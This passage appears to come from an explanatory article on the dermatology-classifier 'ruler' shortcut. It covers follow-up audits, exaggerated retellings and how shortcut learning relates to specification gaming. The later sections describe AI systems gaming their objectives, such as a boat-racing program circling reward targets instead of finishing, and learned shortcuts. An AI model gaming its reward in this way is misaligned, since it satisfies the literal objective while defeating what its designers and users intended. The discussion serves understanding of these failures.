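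Dreyer and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of the artifacts. Switching off 40 units linked to them slightly improved accuracy on clean images, but the network remained highly sensitive to reddened skin and to pasted-in rulers and plasters cut from real photographs. Its response to artifacts evidently did not depend on those units alone. Retraining worked much better. The team removed the affected training images they had found and pasted artifacts at random onto the others, so that an artifact no longer predicted the diagnosis.

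Rane and colleagues address a different problem. A cue can look important merely because it correlates with the disease in the images used for the audit. A common method, the linear probe, tests whether a simple formula can detect an artifact from a network's internal activity, but a network may register an artifact without using it for the diagnosis. ICON decomposition instead divides the variation in each layer into shares explained by each artifact, by the diagnosis, and by none of these. Where an artifact and a diagnosis overlap, it attributes the shared variation to the stronger contributor.

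To test this, the team inserted an artificial microscope-lens mark into 0 to 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. The mark's share of the explained variation in the final output rose from about 0 to 43%. For the network trained without the mark, ICON's estimate of that share stayed below 1% in the last two layers, even when the mark and melanoma had a correlation of 0.94 in the audit images. The linear probe's estimate for the same network was as high as 12%, so an auditor using the probe could have reported a shortcut that the network could not have learned.

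Rane and colleagues list rulers among the artifacts but give no figure for how much the network relied on them. They tested reliance only on marks they had inserted. The correlation of 0.18 therefore describes only the images, and the study does not establish whether the network used the rulers already in them.

The tests with inserted marks confirm how well an overall score can hide a shortcut. The team compared each network's balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across the disease classes) on test images with and without the mark. The difference was 0.2 percentage points when 10% of the melanomas had the mark and 7.0 points when 90% did. Only the melanoma images differed between the two tests, and the average covers at least eight classes, so a 7.0-point difference means that sensitivity to melanoma fell by more than 50 points when the mark was absent. The labelled rulers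 accompany about 5% of melanomas, half the proportion that produced the 0.2-point difference.

### Repainting the background

Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, use a network's saliency maps to decide which parts of its training images to change. They worked with HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images, many with a ruler in the upper right corner. One of their mapping methods kept highlighting the ruler. They set the map to zero in that corner of every image, whether or not it contained a ruler, and used the rest of the map to estimate where the lesion was. They kept that area, painted artificial skin of various tones over everything else, and trained a new network on both the original and repainted images.

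The highlighted rulers are weak evidence of a shortcut. Attia and Mukherjee explain that the mapping method responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges, so it might highlight a ruler even if the network gave the ruler little weight. The Stanford team's saliency maps had the opposite problem, since they highlighted the lesion but could not rule out the use of rulers.

Changing the background affected the new network less than the ordinary one. The team placed each of 150 lesions on six artificial skin tones, and the ordinary network changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of cases and the new one in 5.4%. In a larger test, repeated with five training runs, replacing the background lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for the ordinary network and 2.1 for the new one. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same, at 84.8% for the ordinary network and 83.6% for the new one.

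Varying the background improved performance on the altered images, whether or not the replacement used realistic skin tones. A network trained with random backgrounds reached 81.6% on these images, against 81.0% with skin tones, a difference well within chance. The replacement also had to have some texture, since an earlier version of the method that filled the background with one flat colour reached only 56.4%.

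Part of the improvement may have come from the new network's training on artificial backgrounds like those in the test, which the ordinary network had not seen. Nauta and colleagues had found that unfamiliar patches alone could disrupt a network. On 100 real photographs of darker skin, which neither network had trained on, the new one got 66 right and the ordinary one 64. Attia and Mukherjee also did not test rulers separately. Their method paints over a ruler along with the skin, so the results cannot show how much of the original instability came from rulers.

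### The information a ruler gives about size

Painting over rulers removes the scale that shows how large a lesion is. A diameter above 6 millimetres is one of the usual warning signs of melanoma, and it cannot be measured from a photograph without a scale. The GraphDerm system uses rulers to measure lesions. Yousefzadeh and colleagues pasted artificial rulers onto the images that had none, to train a network to find rulers and measure the spacing of their marks. The spacing gives the number of pixels per millimetre, which the system uses to calculate the lesion's area and perimeter in real units.

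GraphDerm then links each image to others with similar measurements and patient details, and uses the links to help classify it. Its AUC was 0.981, against 0.944 for a network that used the images alone. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from size, because the links also depend on age, sex, body site and image source. Image source could also be a shortcut if some clinics contributed more cancers than others.

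A classifier that responds to rulers could therefore, in principle, be using them to measure the lesion rather than treating them as a sign that a doctor was worried. Researchers could test this by keeping the ruler in the picture and changing only the spacing of its marks. This should change the output of a network that uses the scale, but not of one that responds only to the ruler's presence. None of these audits includes such a test.

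## The ruler story as retold and as a lesson about machine learning

The Stanford team's remark about rulers spread as an anecdote while other researchers tested how ink and scale bars affect classifiers. Some people repeated the remark accurately, but others claimed that the network recognised nothing but rulers. The team had said that the network was "more likely" to call a lesion malignant when there was a ruler beside it.

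### Retellings that keep to the team's account

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna published a list of cases in which AI systems had met their objectives as written but not as intended. *How AI Agents Cheat*, a post on the blog kottke.org that November, quoted an entry in which the AI learns that "lesions photographed next to a ruler are more likely to be malignant". This is a fair summary of what the team wrote in its letter, although the sentence doesn't mention Stanford or cite a source. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) paraphrased the entry just as carefully.

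Some of the social media posts that Altmetric lists for the *Nature* paper are even closer to Novoa's account. One poster wrote that the algorithm "tends to call it cancer" if there is a ruler, because images with rulers in the dataset are more likely to be malignant. Another explained in French that doctors add a ruler when they are in doubt or when the cancer is obvious, and that the network had learned this along with other features. Most longer versions leave out either the doctors' judgement or the other features.

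A third poster directed readers to The Daily Beast's interview with Novoa for the ruler story, and to a 2019 thread about the ink study for a good analysis. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei were similarly careful in 2021 when they cited Winkler and colleagues rather than the *Nature* paper. Winkler's team had measured the effects of ink and scale bars.

### Claims that go beyond the record

In the 2019 thread, the cardiologist Eric Topol called the ruler in the *Nature* paper the "classic medical neural net fake out". Altmetric lists dozens of reposts. Esteva and colleagues never mention rulers in the paper, though a reader of the thread could easily conclude that they reported the effect there. The same misattribution appears in research by Attia and Mukherjee, who in 2026 cited the *Nature* paper, along with two others, for the claim that classifiers "routinely learn spurious background correlations".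 The right sources are Novoa's interviews and the 2018 letter, because citing the *Nature* paper makes an informal observation look like a measured result.

The most common exaggeration is that the network was only a ruler detector. In her popular book on AI, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019), Janelle Shane wrote that the Stanford researchers "had inadvertently trained a ruler detector instead". Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* described a network that turned out "to actually be looking for the presence of a ruler".

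Boing Boing's *A catalog of ingenious cheats developed by machine-learning systems* (2018) reprinted the entry from Krakovna's list and credited her. In the comments, a reader quoted the entry and then changed its meaning by restating it as "it learned to identify rulers in pictures, not skin cancer".

The published scores make this version very unlikely. A classifier based only on whether a ruler is present has an AUC of (1 + *m* − *b*) / 2, where *m* is the share of malignant images with a ruler and *b* the share of benign ones. To reach 0.91, *m* would have to exceed *b* by 82 percentage points, as it would if rulers appeared in 91% of the malignant images and 9% of the benign ones. The network scored above 0.91 in all three comparisons with dermatologists, so each would have required a gap at least that wide.

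In the public ISIC 2019 collection, the gap between melanomas and other lesions is about 9 points. Doctors had been worried enough to biopsy the benign lesions in the Stanford tests, which probably narrowed the gap there. The network could also sort images into nine broad kinds of skin disease, which it could not have done from the presence of a ruler alone. Rulers may still have contributed substantially, but they can hardly have been all that the network used.

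Alex quotes a version that adds false evidence to the exaggeration, in which saliency methods revealed that a ruler was "the single most influential thing" the model looked for. The team's published saliency maps highlighted the lesions, and neither Novoa nor the letter mentions any maps that highlighted rulers. Shane makes a smaller mistake, describing the task as telling skin cancer from healthy skin. The network had to tell cancers from benign lesions, which is much harder.

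The network classified its test photographs as well as Esteva and colleagues reported, but some people infer from the ruler story that its accuracy was worthless. A Spanish-language post in Altmetric's list links to the *Nature* paper as an example of the "grandes fiascos" (great fiascos) in medical image analysis that major journals had "validated". The ruler is a reason to doubt that the network would do as well where doctors use rulers differently. How serious that doubt is depends on how much of the score came from rulers, which nobody has measured.

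Another poster wrote that leading models "can fail miserably when tested with real world data" and gave the ruler as the example. The post presents a warning about what could happen as something that did happen. None of the paper, the interviews or the letter describes the network in clinical use or mentions a patient it misdiagnosed because of a ruler.

Topol's thread could also lead a hurried reader to confuse the Stanford network with the one in the ink experiment. Topol addressed it to *JAMA Dermatology* and Heidelberg University, the journal and home institution of the ink study, and compared that study's AUC with the *Nature* paper's. The Heidelberg group tested a commercial classifier trained on different images, so its results cannot substitute for the figure that the Stanford team never gave.

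### The doctor's suspicion

Many retellings leave out why rulers appeared more often in photos of cancer. In Shane's version, many of the tumours "had been photographed next to rulers for scale", which makes the link sound accidental. In Novoa's account, a ruler was informative because it meant an expert suspected cancer.

The correlation is still spurious, but Attia and Mukherjee overstate the point when they write that it exists "for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks". A lesion's appearance is a large part of what worries a dermatologist.

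A classifier that relies on this suspicion is least useful outside the clinic, where people need it most. Esteva and colleagues hoped that mobile devices could extend the reach of dermatologists there. But a photo someone takes of a mole at home doesn't reflect a dermatologist's suspicion. The person might leave out the ruler, which could make the classifier less likely to label the mole malignant, or include one because an app asks for it, which could make that label more likely.

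In a clinic, the classifier can pick up the doctor's suspicion from the ruler, but the doctor already knows about that suspicion. Suppose a lesion's appearance suggests a 20% chance that it is malignant, and a doctor who has also examined the patient raises this to 43%, tripling the odds. The doctor then photographs the lesion with a ruler. A classifier that triples the odds for a ruler, like the one in the earlier invented example, also arrives at 43%. If the doctor treats the ruler as new evidence and triples the odds again, the estimate rises to 69%, although nobody has learned anything more about the lesion.

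### Shortcut learning and distribution shift

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. The paper distinguishes them from overfitting, in which a network learns rules that work only on its training images. Testing on new images from the same source reveals overfitting, but a network that relies on a shortcut passes that test and fails only on images from elsewhere.

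One poster in Altmetric's list, writing in Turkish, called the Stanford case overfitting and added that splitting the data into training, validation and test sets does not solve the problem. The poster is right about splitting, but "overfitting" is the wrong word because an overfitted model performs worse on the test set, and a model that relies on rulers can still score well there if rulers also accompany malignant lesions in the test images.

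The Stanford report meets only part of the definition. The network did well on a standard kind of test, and members of the team said it had learned to associate rulers with malignancy, which they had not intended. Their statement is the only evidence of that association, though they were in a good position to know. They did not show that the network's performance failed to transfer. The report is therefore good evidence of a probable shortcut but does not fully demonstrate one.

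The coloured patches that Nauta and colleagues studied make a better teaching example, because there are figures for the link in the data, the good performance on ordinary test images and the failure when patches appeared beside cancers.

Geirhos and colleagues also warn against crediting a network with a sophisticated ability when a shortcut could explain its score. People who call the Stanford network a ruler detector make the opposite mistake by attributing its whole score to a shortcut without asking whether a ruler could have produced it.

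The case includes a prediction about distribution shift but no measurement of it. Novoa's warning about stray rulers is sound, but the team reported no test at a second clinic. Winkler and colleagues measured failures, but they caused them by adding marks, not by moving a classifier to a clinic with different habits.

Accuracy can also fall on real photographs from a new source without any known shortcut. Attia and Mukherjee's ordinary network classified 64 of 100 photographs of darker skin correctly, a much worse result than on images from its own collection. By their statistical measure, 37 of those photographs were unlike the training data. The network got only about 13 of these right, compared with 81% of the other 63. The sample is small, and the researchers did not trace the errors to any particular cue. But the result is a reason not to assume that a drop in accuracy at a new clinic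 must come from something like a ruler.

### Whether the network gamed its specification

Krakovna's list includes the ruler case, which implies that it is also an example of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that fulfils "the literal specification of an objective" without producing the result people wanted. In a standard example, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game was rewarded for hitting targets along the track, so it went in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

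The ruler can reasonably be put in the same category. The Stanford team wanted a network that recognised cancer from the look of a lesion, but they rewarded agreement with the labels on the training images. A ruler helped the network match those labels without using the lesion's appearance. In both cases the designers rewarded a stand-in for what they wanted, and the program found an easier way to earn the reward.

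The fault lay in the skin classifier's data, and the network optimised exactly the objective it was given. But so did the boat, so this doesn't settle the matter. A more useful difference is when the behaviour goes wrong. The boat fails at racing during training, while its score stays high. The skin classifier's training score measured correct diagnoses, which were what the team wanted. In a clinic where rulers had no link to the diagnosis, its diagnoses and its score by the same measure would both get worse, so it would no longer satisfy even the literal objective.

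Defenders of the label can reply that developers choose the training images, so the images are part of the specification, and a misleading collection is a faulty specification. The disagreement depends largely on whether one accepts this argument. But if one does, almost any error that a classifier picks up from unrepresentative data would count as specification gaming, and the term would no longer distinguish a badly chosen reward from a badly chosen sample.

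*Goal misgeneralization* is a closer fit. The term describes a system that does well in training and then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, even though its designers specified the objective correctly. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trains alongside an expert that does so. It learns to follow the expert, which works only while the expert is present and correct. A classifier that relies on rulers also follows an expert, the dermatologist who decided which lesions to measure. But a program that labels single photographs need not have a goal, and "shortcut" describes the same fault without implying one.

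The list may no longer include the ruler example. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a third party's copy with entries up to 2021, does not contain it. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, another copy with entries up to 2023, does not contain it either, though this copy consists of specification gaming cases despite its heading.

The later copy gives an intended goal and a misspecified goal for most entries. For the boat, the misspecified goal is hitting the reward blocks along the track. The skin classifier has no obvious misspecified goal, since matching correct diagnoses is not an obviously wrong goal. The later copy also lacks the earlier copy's entry on networks that classified mushrooms by exploiting the alternating order of edible and poisonous examples. That problem also came from how people presented the data. The editors may have decided that such cases belonged elsewhere, but neither copy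 explains the omissions.

### The tank story

The ruler story closely resembles an older one about tanks. In the usual version, researchers train a neural network to spot tanks in photographs for the military. It does very well, but then someone notices that the photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. Tellers disagree about which military it was, when it happened and which photographs were sunny. Nobody has traced the story to a particular network or to a person who worked on it.

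The writer Gwern Branwen's web page about the tale also collects better-documented alternatives. Nine entries in the 2021 copy of Krakovna's list link to that page as their source.

Unlike the tank story, the ruler story has an original account that readers can compare with retellings. Novoa, who worked on the project, described the problem under his own name within a year of the paper and explained why rulers and malignancy went together. He and four colleagues later made the same point in a letter. A reader can therefore see that "more likely to call it cancer" has become "a ruler detector" and correct it.

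Novoa's account is also specific enough to test. Novoa specifies which mark misleads the classifier, in which direction and why, so researchers can add a ruler to a photograph and see whether the malignancy score rises.
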